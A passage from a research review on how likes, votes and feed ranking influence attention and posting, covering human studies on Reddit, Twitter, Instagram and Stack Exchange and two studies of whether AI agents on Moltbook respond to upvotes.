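where v_i is the visibility of the product's position, q_i is its quality, d_i is its number of past purchases, and r measures how strongly buyers respond to that number. If the ranking never changes and r is between 0 and 1, early luck washes out and the market always settles at the same shares. At that point each product's share of new purchases equals its share of past ones, which makes the share proportional to (v_i q_i)^(1/(1 − r)). With r = 0.5, a product in a position that is twice as visible ends up with four times the sales of an equally good rival. Displayed counts can therefore amplify an advantage in position even if the platform never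 re-sorts the list. If r is greater than 1, one product will typically take the whole market, and early luck can decide which.

### Adding random votes to live sites

Adding a vote to a comment can change how later readers vote on it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this on an unnamed news site in *Social influence bias* (2013). According to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. An added up-vote made later up-votes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the rating after an added down-vote.

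Whether these effects came from the displayed score depends on how the site sorted its comments. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, describe its ranking as based only on time. If so, the added vote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's position, so position cannot explain the 25% increase. Even then, the higher rating may not mean that readers thought better of the comments, because Muchnik and colleagues found that the added votes also led more people to vote, and most votes on the site were positive anyway.

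Glenski and Weninger ran an experiment on Reddit, where votes change the order of posts. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave new posts an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded their scores four days later. Across 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5%, not counting the added vote. Posts given an up-vote were also 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. These figures measure the effect of the whole feedback loop, since the added vote changed both the post's visible score and its rank.

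The difference between the 11% on Reddit and the 25% on the other site does not measure the effect of rank. The 11% is for posts and the 25% for comments, and the sites had different users and different ways of voting. Exposure may therefore still have had an effect on Reddit, where a vote also brings exposure, even though the figure there is smaller.

Glenski and Weninger also experimented with Reddit comments. An up-vote had no clear effect on a comment's average final score, but a down-vote lowered it by 37%. Exposure may explain why readers corrected down-votes on the other site but not on Reddit. In a list ordered by time, a down-voted comment stays where readers can see it and disagree. Reddit moves it down the list and by default displays only the top 200 comments on a post.

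The result for comments is less reliable than the one for posts. The program chose among the three treatments with equal probability, and the groups of posts are almost equal in size, but the final data contain 35,704 up-voted comments, 31,830 down-voted ones and 28,952 with no added vote. Chance could hardly produce such uneven groups. Glenski and Weninger also give the total number of comments as 128,316 in one place and 96,486 in another, so many comments may have dropped out of the data, and at different rates in the three groups.

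### Using an answer's arrival time

Researchers who cannot add votes to a site have to use its records. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, studied three Stack Exchange sites, where people vote on answers and the highest-scoring answers appear first by default. They recorded each answer's score and position after the first 5% of all votes on a question's answers, estimated how these affected later votes, and repeated the analysis with cutoffs of up to 30%. An ordinary regression would exaggerate the influence of early votes, because a good answer tends to get many votes both early and late.

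Dev and colleagues therefore looked for instruments, meaning chance factors that affect later votes only by shifting an answer's early score and position. They chose the time between the question and the answer, and whether the answer arrived first, second or third. An answer that arrives sooner has longer to collect votes before the cutoff. The method first predicts early score and position from these instruments, then relates later votes to the predicted values. This should exclude differences in early score that came from an answer's quality.

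At the 5% cutoff, the estimated effects were:

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of position by nearly half on the English site, but barely at all on the mathematics site. One vote and one position are different units, so the table does not show which matters more.

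These estimates depend on the validity of the instruments, and arrival time could affect later votes in other ways. Experts may answer faster and also write better answers. Dev and colleagues control for the answerer's reputation, which they admit is an imperfect measure of expertise. Someone who answers late can read the earlier answers and improve on them, and a very late answer has less time left to collect votes. Dev and colleagues also number the top position 1, so their positive coefficients would literally mean that answers lower on the page got more votes. Presumably they reversed the scale before running the regression.

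### Attention or judgement

A high position could bring more likes because more people look there, or because readers take a high rank as a sign of quality. Chan and colleagues tested both possibilities in an experiment using screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. Participants first chose one to three posts they wanted to read more about. The odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half of the ten posts than when it was at the top. Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices.

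The participants then rated six of the ten posts, including some they had passed over, for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. Rank had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. This supports the assumption behind views times appeal, that moving a post changes how many people look at it but not how much those who look like it. The support is indirect because the participants rated posts on request and could not "like" them.

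The effect of position was also much smaller than on Mechanical Turk. The top post received 13% of all choices and the bottom one 9%, while the top of Hogg and Lerman's list received five times as much attention as the middle. Participants had two minutes to look at ten posts, so most probably saw the whole list, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had to scroll through 100 stories. Few readers reach the end of a real feed, so it is much more like the longer list.

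Visible counts had no significant effect in this experiment, but the data do not rule one out. Chan and colleagues estimate that each additional 1,000 upvotes raised the odds of choosing a post by 0.3%, with an interval from −0.6% to 1.2%. At the upper end of that interval, a post with 20,000 more upvotes than another would have 27% higher odds of being chosen.

### Hiding who gave the like

Readers may also hold back a like because other people can see that they gave it. On 12 June 2024, X stopped showing users who had liked other people's posts, though authors could still see who had liked their own. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether likes increased for accounts that people might not want to endorse in public, including politicians, extremists and sex workers. They collected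 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after.

Likes for these accounts rose by 1% relative to likes for actors, singers, gamers and technology commentators, with an interval from −2.3% to 4.4%. Chuai and colleagues regard 1% as the smallest change that would matter, so they can rule out a large increase but not an increase of 1%.

X hid the names of the people who liked a post but kept the count, so the study by Chuai and colleagues does not test the effect of displaying a score. They state that likes kept the same weight in the ranking, but they did not measure this. If people had become more willing to like these accounts' posts, the ranking would probably have shown the posts to more people, who would have added further likes. The comparison between accounts would not have separated the effect of greater willingness from the effect of wider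 exposure. If the posts were getting fewer views for some other reason, that could also have hidden an increase in willingness.

Their second comparison avoids most of this problem by measuring likes relative to reposts of the same posts. Anyone who could like a post could also repost it, so a change in views should affect both numbers about equally. Likes fell by 1% relative to reposts, with an interval from −2.5% to 0.5%. Unless willingness to repost also changed, this suggests that people who saw a post were no more willing to like it than before.

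Many X users may not have known that their likes had become private. When Chuai and colleagues surveyed 203 users, almost half said they had first heard about the change from the survey. The same users rated themselves about three to five points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to like posts on subjects such as abortion and immigration if only the post's author could see the like.

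## Evidence that likes train people, and what it leaves open

Likes could teach an author how often to post or what to post. An author who gets more likes on every kind of post has a reason to post more, but no reason to prefer one kind to another. If the likes go mainly to jokes, the author has a reason to write more jokes, even if they don't post more overall.

A growing audience could lead people to post more whether or not they care about likes, which is a problem for studies of how much people post. It is less of a problem for studies of what they post, because a larger audience brings more likes to every kind of post. But events in the news can make one kind of post both more popular and more common for a few days. Most of these studies follow the same people over time, which rules out differences between authors as an explanation, but not audience growth or news events.

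### Likes and the time between posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) compared people who post with rats that press a lever for food. A rat that gets food at a higher rate presses faster, because it misses more food each time it pauses. To see whether likes work the same way, they analysed 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 users and 190,721 posts by 2,127 members of forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

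In their model, an author waits τ days before posting and then compares the likes with what the wait and the effort cost. The difference is the prediction error,

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ,

where R is the number of likes, C reflects the effort of posting, and R̄ is the author's running estimate of the net reward per day. Posting in quick succession takes more effort, so C/τ falls as the wait gets longer. The reward missed by waiting, R̄τ, rises. After each post, the model raises R̄ if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. It also adjusts the usual wait. If the author waited longer than last time and δ was negative, for example, later waits become shorter.

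For a given R̄, the sum of the two costs is smallest when τ = √(C/R̄). An author with C = 8 and R̄ = 2 should post every two days. If R̄ rises to 8, the author should post every day.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted better than one in which the average gap between posts never changes. When a user's R̄ was relatively high, the next gap was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter. The difference was 8% in the men's fashion forum, 16% in women's fashion and 18% in gardening. Lindström and colleagues also ran a Granger test and found that, in all four datasets, earlier likes improved the prediction of the next gap once the earlier gaps were known.

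Ranking probably explains little of this. The Instagram users had all entered a photography contest in 2014, and Instagram showed its main feed in time order until 2016. Forum threads usually run in time order too, so a like does not move a post up. But exposure varied for other reasons, such as users gaining followers, and the data don't include view counts. In spring, gardeners have more to photograph and more people visit a gardening forum, so likes would rise and the gaps between posts would shorten at the same time. Lindström and colleagues controlled for the day of the week, the number of the post in the user's history and the likes on the previous post, but these controls don't remove a seasonal pattern.

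Another problem is that R̄ depends on the author's own pace as well as on likes. Suppose R̄ = 2, C = 1 and every post gets ten likes. After a one-day wait, δ is 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, so R̄ goes up. After a seven-day wait, δ is 10 − 0.14 − 14 = −4.1, so R̄ goes down. Someone who posts daily on holiday and weekly at work will therefore have a higher R̄ on holiday, which will correctly predict short gaps even though likes per post never changed. The learning model may have fitted better partly because it can follow such busy spells, which the model with a constant average gap cannot.

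The Granger test avoids this problem by accounting for earlier gaps. However, its result shows only that likes help predict the next gap, not whether more likes make it shorter or longer.

### Posting memes for 25 minutes

Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers drew the numbers at random. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Gaps between posts were about 11% longer in the half with fewer likes.

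The quality of the memes, events in the news and growth in the audience cannot explain this difference, because none of them affected the number of likes. This is good evidence that likes can change how often people post without any change in actual exposure. Participants may still have believed their exposure had changed, since someone who gets 15 likes instead of 5 could reasonably think more people are watching. Showing everyone the same number of viewers would have ruled this out.

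The experiment also helps check the model. Lindström and colleagues found that gaps differed by about 28% between periods of high and low R̄, compared with 11% between the two halves of the session. They treat this as further support for the model. But only the comparison between the halves relies on random assignment, and the larger figure may include busy spells unrelated to likes. If so, the 18% on Instagram is probably too high as well.

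### Habits and the order of events

Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalysed data from the same Instagram collection and found that likes on the previous post were associated with quicker posting mainly among people who posted rarely. They warn that the data do not show when the likes arrived, so some may have come after the next post. A new post can bring visitors to an author's profile, where they like older posts too, and in that case quick posting would cause the likes.

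To establish the order of reactions and posts, Anderson and Wood followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Research assistants checked for new reactions about every 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after more positive reactions, while people with strong habits showed no clear change. Those with strong habits said they cared about feedback at least as much as the others did, and more on one of the two measures of habit.

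When Anderson and Wood added up the reactions to the last five posts instead of using only the latest one, everyone seemed to post more slowly after more positive feedback. Few participants had posted often enough to test this well. The study also counted reactions but not views. If an author's friends happen to be online one evening, the author will get more reactions and have more reason to post again.

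Other studies also find a large role for habit. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation that followed 400 Twitter users for two weeks, found that very frequent posters kept posting regardless of the feedback they received. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) used data on 2,696 Twitter users and concluded that posting reflects a mixture of reward learning and habit, with more habit among frequent posters. *Habit, Reward, and Social Learning In Online Posting Behaviour* (Sero and Lindström, 2026) analysed 3.3 million Bluesky posts and found that habit, likes and the posts people saw from others all played a part in posting. Allowing for habit reduces the risk of mistaking a steady routine for a response to likes, but it does not help to separate the effect of likes from the effect of views.

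### Quicker posting after fewer likes

Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann, in a poster called *Why People Post*, report the opposite of what reward learning predicts. Across more than 1.2 million posts, the 3,500 users posted again sooner when their last post had received fewer likes. A working paper, also called *Why People Post*, reports the same pattern on Instagram, Twitter and Mastodon.

Nitsch and colleagues suggest that people treat likes as a measure of status, and post when they expect the next post to improve on their current status. A very successful post raises current status more than it raises expectations, so its author is likely to wait before posting again. In an experiment with 200 social media users, the researchers varied the likes on each person's last post and the expectations that a news feed created. Participants were more willing to post again when they could expect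 to do better than last time. This supports the theory, but does not show that status explains the pattern on real platforms.

The findings of Lindström and Nitsch may be compatible, because R̄ summarises many posts and Nitsch and colleagues looked at only the last one. A long run of likes could make posting seem worthwhile, even if one popular post leaves its author satisfied for a few days.

Causation could also run in the other direction. If a new post draws readers away from the previous one, posting again quickly will leave the earlier post with fewer likes. A ranking rule that limits repeated posts by one author, such as X's, could strengthen this effect. Mastodon shows its main feed in time order, so ranking cannot be the whole explanation, but readers there still have limited attention. Nitsch and colleagues controlled for individual differences and time of posting, among other things,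 but those controls would not remove an effect of the next post on the previous post's likes.

### Depression and the response to likes

Averages may also hide differences between people. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (JAMA Psychiatry, 2026), Mirea, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 17 million tweets by 7,736 users. They related the number of posts on one day to the average likes per post on the day before, comparing each user with that user's own average and controlling for how much the user had posted the day before.

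| Source of users | Measure of depression | Relation between likes and next-day posts | Difference associated with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's records | Diagnosis mentioned in a tweet | 0.030 | +0.013 |
| Advertisements on Twitter | One question about the past four weeks | 0.006 (not significant) | +0.026 |
| Crowdsourcing site | Questionnaire on symptoms | −0.017 | +0.008 |

The coefficients are standardised, so a value of 0.030 means that when likes were one standard deviation higher, the number of posts the next day was 0.03 standard deviations higher. The average relation between likes and posting was positive in one dataset, close to zero in another and negative in the third. Mirea and colleagues suggest that it was negative in the third because people in that sample generally received few likes.

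Depression was associated with a stronger response to likes in all three datasets. The evidence is weaker in the second dataset, where the difference was no longer significant when the analysis used all five possible answers instead of dividing people into two groups. Mirea and colleagues point out that the study cannot show whether depression makes people more responsive to likes or the other way round.

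The researchers did not know when the likes arrived, so they counted each like on the day of the post. They justify this with evidence that half of a tweet's engagement typically comes within about 80 minutes. But the other half comes later, and some of it may come because the user has posted again.

The study has no data on views either. Exposure would not create a difference between depressed and other users if it biased everyone's results equally, but it might if depressed users' time online varied more. In an active week, someone might reply to more people, get more likes in return and post more the next day. The retweet results are some evidence against audience size as the explanation. A retweet puts a post in front of new readers, so if depressed users were responding to a larger audience, they should also respond more strongly to retweets. They did in only one of the three datasets.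 But retweets may have been harder to study, as Mirea and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning to express outrage

For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about the hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed from a plane by force. A classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified moral outrage with 75% accuracy.

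For each user, Brady and colleagues related the number of outraged tweets on one day to the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. Their regression also took account of

- the number of outraged tweets on each of the previous seven days, and the feedback they received on the earlier days;
- the feedback on the user's other tweets over the same week;
- how much the user tweeted and how many followers the user had;
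- how many tweets contained links or media.

When the feedback for outrage doubled, such as from 5 to 10 likes and shares, users expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. At that rate, someone who writes one outraged tweet a day would write an extra one every five to seven weeks if the feedback stayed at the higher level. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across a network, and that political leaders may see much larger jumps in feedback.

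General audience growth is a poor explanation for this result, since the regression controls for feedback on the user's other tweets. The effect also seems fairly specific to outrage. When Brady and colleagues repeated the analysis for negative tweets in general, they found a smaller effect among the Kavanaugh users and none among the United users. Outrage also increased after feedback that was better than the user's average over the previous week, as one would expect if people learn from prediction errors. Results for worse-than-usual feedback differed between the two groups.

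News events are harder to rule out as an explanation. The result held when Brady and colleagues controlled for differences between days, which removes the effect of a story that makes everyone angrier. But a court ruling on guns may matter only to users who follow that subject. Their angry tweets could get more attention on Monday because more people are interested, and new details could give them more to be angry about on Tuesday.

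The researchers also had no data on views, and Twitter's ranking could have influenced both the likes and the user's next tweets. A user who expresses more outrage because a higher rank brought extra likes is still learning from likes, but the ranking has made approval look greater than it was. Brady and colleagues similarly say that feeds can shape behaviour by affecting how many people see a post.

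Exposure can also increase outrage when the author ignores likes. A tweet that spreads beyond the author's followers may reach political opponents, whose replies may provoke the author to post more angry tweets the next day. In the regression, this would appear as an effect of the likes the tweet received. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their Twitter data cannot establish cause and effect.

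### Choosing tweets for a bonus

They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each in a simulated version of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 political tweets. For some, most of the tweets expressed outrage, and for others, none did. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose either an outraged or a neutral tweet to share and saw how many likes it received.

In one experiment, outraged tweets received more likes on average. Participants who had seen a neutral feed mostly chose a neutral tweet in the first round, but their odds of choosing an outraged one rose by about 10% per round. Those who had seen an outraged feed chose outrage more often even before they had received any likes, and their odds rose by about 4% per round. Some of what looks like training by likes on a real platform could therefore come from reading other people's posts.

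In the other experiment, each participant got more likes for the kind of tweet that matched the feed. People learned to choose neutral tweets when those earned more likes, and did so faster than others learned to choose outrage. Outrage may spread on Twitter because readers there reward it, but these results give no reason to think that people learn it more easily than other styles.

Since the researchers set the likes, neither a larger audience nor a news event could have produced them. The experiments show that people can work out which content gets likes and will choose more of it. But the researchers told participants to learn what the network liked and tied a possible bonus to their total likes, so someone who wanted only the money would have behaved the same way. The experiments leave open whether likes alone would have changed participants' choices, and whether people would change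 what they write as readily as they change which tweets they share.

### Choosing where to post

An author can also respond to feedback by moving to another community. *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (Das and Lavoie, 2014) models this choice using 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 Reddit users. In the model, each community has a propensity, and a user chooses it with probability equal to its share of the total. After each contribution, all propensities shrink slightly, and the chosen community's propensity grows by an amount that depends on the replies and votes received there.

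Suppose a user has propensities of 6 for a cooking community and 4 for a cycling one, so the chance of choosing cycling is 40%. The user posts about cycling and receives feedback worth 2. If old propensities shrink by 10%, cooking falls to 5.4 and cycling becomes 3.6 + 2 = 5.6. The chance of choosing cycling is now about 51%. The full model also spreads a small part of each reward over other communities, so users keep exploring.

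The model predicted users' choices better than several alternatives, including ones that gave more weight to recent activity without using feedback. This suggests that replies and votes help predict where people will post next, but it does not show that the feedback attracted them. A growing cycling community, for example, has more people to reply and more discussions to join, so both feedback and participation would increase. Replies also invite answers, and a user who returns to answer a question has posted in the same community again without necessarily having learned to prefer it.

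### Votes on news comments

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, came closer to separating the quality of a post from the votes it received. They studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites, where readers could vote comments up or down. They measured feedback by the proportion of votes that were positive, which, unlike the number of likes, does not automatically rise with extra exposure.

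People also seem to care more about the proportion of up-votes than the number when they can see both kinds of vote. When Cheng and colleagues asked 66 people how they would feel about various combinations of votes, the proportion explained 92% of the variation in the average answers, while the number of up-votes explained only 41%. People who post on sites without down-votes cannot see this proportion, so they may pay more attention to the total.

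Cheng and colleagues estimated text quality by training a model to predict a comment's proportion of up-votes from its words. They then paired authors whose comments had almost the same predicted score but very different votes. The paired authors also had similar numbers of past comments and similar proportions of up-votes on them. On CNN's site this produced 35,640 pairs. Every comment had at least ten votes, and in 70–80% of cases its proportion of up-votes was within 1% of the final value when the author posted again.

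The text of a user's next three comments got worse after negative votes but showed no consistent change after positive ones. If votes trained people the way food trains a rat, negative votes should have made the comments better, or at least less frequent.

The matching may have created part of this decline. Before matching, the average text score was 0.885 for comments with positive votes and 0.810 for those with negative votes. The matched comments averaged 0.828 in both groups, so the authors with negative votes had written slightly better than was typical for their group. Their later comments would tend to fall back towards the usual level even if the votes had no effect. The praised authors had written worse than was typical for their group, so by the same reasoning they should have improved, but they showed no clear improvement. Matching on past votes reduces the problem but may not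 remove it, because the text model predicted actual votes only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22.

Readers also became harsher. On CNN, the proportion of up-votes on an author's later comments in the same discussion was 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their text. A researcher who used later votes to measure quality would have blamed this drop on the author's writing. Evidence about the effects of up-votes has the same problem. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites research on Reddit in which highly upvoted users later wrote posts that got even more positive feedback. Those users may have learned to write better, but readers may also have recognised them or seen their posts more often.

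Negative votes also led people to comment more. People wrote about 30% more often after negative feedback and 20% more often after positive feedback, while those whose comments received no feedback wrote about 15% less. Cheng and colleagues say in their summary that positive feedback does not encourage people to write more, but from these figures it appears to, though less than negative feedback does.

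People who received negative votes did not start commenting less often, which they should have done if approval were the main influence. Getting a response of any kind seems to have mattered more. Comments with ten votes had certainly been read, while many with none may hardly have been seen. But a busy discussion brings a comment more voters and also gives its author more to answer. Without boosting some comments at random, nobody can tell how much of the difference in later commenting came from being read.

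## Do AI agents learn from upvotes? Two studies of Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post in topical forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, and each agent has a running total of votes called karma. Humans are only allowed to watch, although *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some seemed to be posing as agents. Two research teams studied the site's first weeks. One found that agents ignore votes, and the other found that agents respond strongly to them.

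### How votes work on Moltbook

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. To join, an agent reads a file of instructions to come back regularly, download a checklist from Moltbook and work through it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of these files. Until 5 February the instructions were to check in about every four hours, and after that every 30 minutes.

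According to Moltbook's technical documentation, an agent can request posts sorted by hot, new, top or rising. The documentation gives no formula for "hot", but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the feeds as ranked by score. An upvote can therefore make a post more visible to agents that read the hot or top posts, but not to those that read the newest ones. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook and told them to read the 25 newest posts. Outsiders cannot see which order other agents use, so they cannot tell how strong visibility-driven amplification is on the site.

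Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days had no upvotes. Upvotes were barely correlated with a post's length (0.06) and somewhat more correlated with its number of comments (0.32). They attribute the correlation with comments to visibility-driven amplification, but posts that agents like would also attract both comments and upvotes, so the correlation alone does not establish it. Content also matters to some extent. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that philosophical posts got 1.58 times as many upvotes as other posts with the same number of comments.

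Timing seems to matter as well. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that accounts that joined early had far more upvotes, though this was before any correction for the extra time they had to collect them. Some votes have little to do with approval. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth recorded 26,729 upvotes on a post that predicted it would get many upvotes and apologised for tricking agents into giving them.

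### How an agent could respond to a score

A language model can respond to a score without being changed by further training. If the score is in the text the model is reading when it writes a post, the model can take it into account. This is learning in context, and it ends when that text is gone. An agent can also note in a file that a certain post did well and read the note before writing the next one. This is stored memory, and it lasts as long as the agent keeps using the file.

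OpenClaw supports such files, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) describes them as optional. They are stored on the owners' machines, where researchers cannot read them. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents have no memory between sessions, while other researchers list memory as one of the agents' features. Each account may be true of some agents.

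Either kind of learning requires the agent to see its score. Until about 1 March, the checklist did not tell agents to look at their own posts. An agent could still look up a score or come across its own post in a feed, but many may never have done so. Both main studies of votes use data from before this change.

The agent's owner could also read the scores and rewrite its instructions, in which case the owner has learned from the scores, not the agent. Li (2026) assumed that autonomous agents post at regular intervals, and on that basis classified 54.8% of active agents as human-influenced and only 15.3% as autonomous. But irregular timing is an uncertain sign of human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, and took it as evidence of automated scripts because many actions came less than a second apart.

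### Comparing ten posts with the next ten

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' later posts resemble their earlier successful ones. They divided each agent's history into consecutive windows of ten posts and selected the top 30% and bottom 30% of each window by score (upvotes minus downvotes), three posts each. A language model turned every post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then averaged the embeddings to find a centre for the top posts, the bottom posts, the whole window and the next window.

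The distance between two centres is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they point the same way. The researchers then calculated

Δ_top = distance(next, top) − distance(current, top)

Δ_bottom = distance(next, bottom) − distance(current, bottom)

Net Progress = Δ_bottom − Δ_top.

Suppose the current window is 0.20 from both the top and bottom centres, and the next window is 0.15 from the top and 0.22 from the bottom. Then Δ_top is −0.05, Δ_bottom is 0.02 and Net Progress is 0.07. A positive value means the agent has moved towards its high-scoring posts relative to its low-scoring ones.

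Even an agent that ignores votes will change subjects now and then, so some windows will have positive values by chance. To see how many, Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the scores among the ten posts in each window and repeated the calculation. The real values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped the shuffled ones. They found the same when they compared short word sequences, which might have revealed a change in style, instead of meanings.

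This test should have detected most agents copying their highest-scoring posts, even if the scores came entirely from exposure, because Net Progress measures movement towards high scores whatever produced them. But it could miss an agent that learned what readers approve of. If 10% of readers upvote an agent's technical posts and 5% upvote its jokes, the jokes will still score higher if they get ten times as many views. An agent that learned from the comments that readers preferred the technical posts, and wrote more of them, would then have a negative Net Progress.

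Posts without upvotes also weaken the test. If these posts, 53.9% of the total, were spread at random, about 88% of ten-post windows would contain at least four of them, and the bottom three would be an arbitrary choice among ties. The actual proportion will differ because some agents get far more votes than others, but every arbitrary choice makes the real scores behave more like shuffled ones. Small effects, like the one Brady and colleagues found for outrage on Twitter, would also be hard to see in two overlapping distributions.

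The null result also does not show that agents cannot learn from votes, because an agent that never looked at its scores would produce the same result as one that read them and did not change its behavior.

### Posting after the most upvoted post

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, asked whether agents post more after a success. They took about 45,000 agents with positive karma, found each one's most upvoted post and calculated an output-shift ratio:

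r = posts after the most upvoted post ÷ all posts.

Feng and colleagues interpret a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the agent became more active after its reward. When they sorted the agents by karma, the average ratio fell from about 0.6 among agents with the most karma to about 0.35 at the midpoint, where agents had 5 karma. Below that, it varied too much to show a trend. They conclude that upvotes make agents, especially popular ones, post more.

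However, an agent can have a high ratio without responding to upvotes. If it writes ten posts at a steady pace and the third happens to do best, seven of the ten come afterwards and the ratio is 0.7. The ratio doesn't measure pace, so it would still be 0.7 if the agent had written those seven more slowly. It can also miss a real response. An agent that posted faster after every upvote would have a ratio of zero if its last post was its most popular.

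Nor is 0.5 the right benchmark. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the best, the expected ratio is

(n − 1) ÷ 2n.

This is 0% for an agent with one post, 33% for three posts, 45% for ten and almost 50% for a hundred. An average of 35% at the midpoint is therefore about what one would expect from agents that have three or four posts and don't respond to votes. If agents with more karma also tend to have more posts, their ratios will be higher for the same reason.

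Chance of this kind cannot raise the average above 50%, so something else must explain the 60% among the most popular agents. Those agents may have responded to upvotes, but early exposure could produce the same figure. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% after 5 February, as the site filled with posts. Agents that joined in the first days had less competition, which would tend to give them high karma and an early best post.

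The more frequent check-ins began on the same date. An agent that joined on 30 January and posted at every sixth check-in would write one post a day for six days and then eight a day. If its third post did best, 27 of its first 30 posts would come afterwards, a ratio of 0.9 unrelated to votes.

Shuffling each agent's scores, as Li, Li and Zhou did, would give the right benchmark for its number of posts, but would not remove the effects of early exposure or the new schedule. To remove those effects, Feng and colleagues would have to compare the agents' posting rates with the rates of other agents that joined at the same time and wrote similar posts but happened to get fewer upvotes.

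### Drift away from personas

Feng and colleagues also report a change in what agents post. Many agents have a persona, a short profile description of who they are and what interests them. For 9,214 agents with a usable persona and at least three posts, they compared the persona with the posts before and after the agent's most upvoted one. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents moved further from their persona. Agents with the highest-scoring posts were more likely to do so.

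Agents' posts and comments also became less similar to their personas over time, regardless of the votes they got. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Any change in similarity after an agent's best post would include some of this decline.

Spam is another possible cause. About 57% of posts in the data were short pieces of code that claimed to create units of a digital token, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that wrote about its interests in the first week and then began posting this spam would have moved far from its persona without any influence from votes. If spam posts had a similarity of 0.05 to the persona and the agents' other posts stayed at 0.345, spam would need to make up only 30% of the later posts to produce the drop to 0.256.

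It is also unclear how closely the agents' posts reflected their personas to begin with. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the personas of random agents, the median similarity was 0.49. The similarity before the best post was already lower, at 0.345, although the comparison is rough because the random pairs included comments and a different set of agents.

### How far the results conflict

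The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Net Progress measures what agents post, while the output-shift ratio mainly measures how much they post. Votes could affect one without the other, as likes can in people. For example, an agent that posted twice as often after a success, but on the same mix of subjects, would have a Net Progress near zero.

Persona drift is a change in content, but not necessarily towards whatever earned upvotes. If an agent with a gardening persona has its most successful post about roses and then turns to token spam, it moves away from both its persona and its most rewarded post. Feng and colleagues would count this as drift after a reward, while Li, Li and Zhou would probably find negative Net Progress.

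The studies differ on how much agents change. Li, Li and Zhou compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts and found mostly modest differences, which were smaller for agents that posted more. They also found that agents did not write posts more like a given post after commenting on it. This suggests that reading each other's posts had little effect on what agents wrote either, whereas people on Reddit seem to pick up a community's norms that way.

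Neither study provides good evidence that votes taught agents anything. The null result on content is the more convincing of the two because it has a baseline that shows what agents would do if they ignored their scores. Votes may still affect how much agents post, but the output-shift ratio cannot establish this.

### Who joins and who stays

A later study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), followed Moltbook for 100 days, until 6 May 2026. It measured how similar the posts in each of 42 submolts were from week to week. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 submolts and less alike in eight. If agents were learning what their community rewards, those that stayed longest should have converged most. But long-term members did not become significantly more alike in any of the 12 submolts that converged overall.

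Newcomers' first posts, however, already resembled those in the submolt they chose, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen alternative. Agents whose posts were closer to the submolt's norm also stayed slightly longer, averaging 3.7 weeks against 3.4. A community can therefore develop its own style through who joins and who leaves, without any agent changing how it writes.

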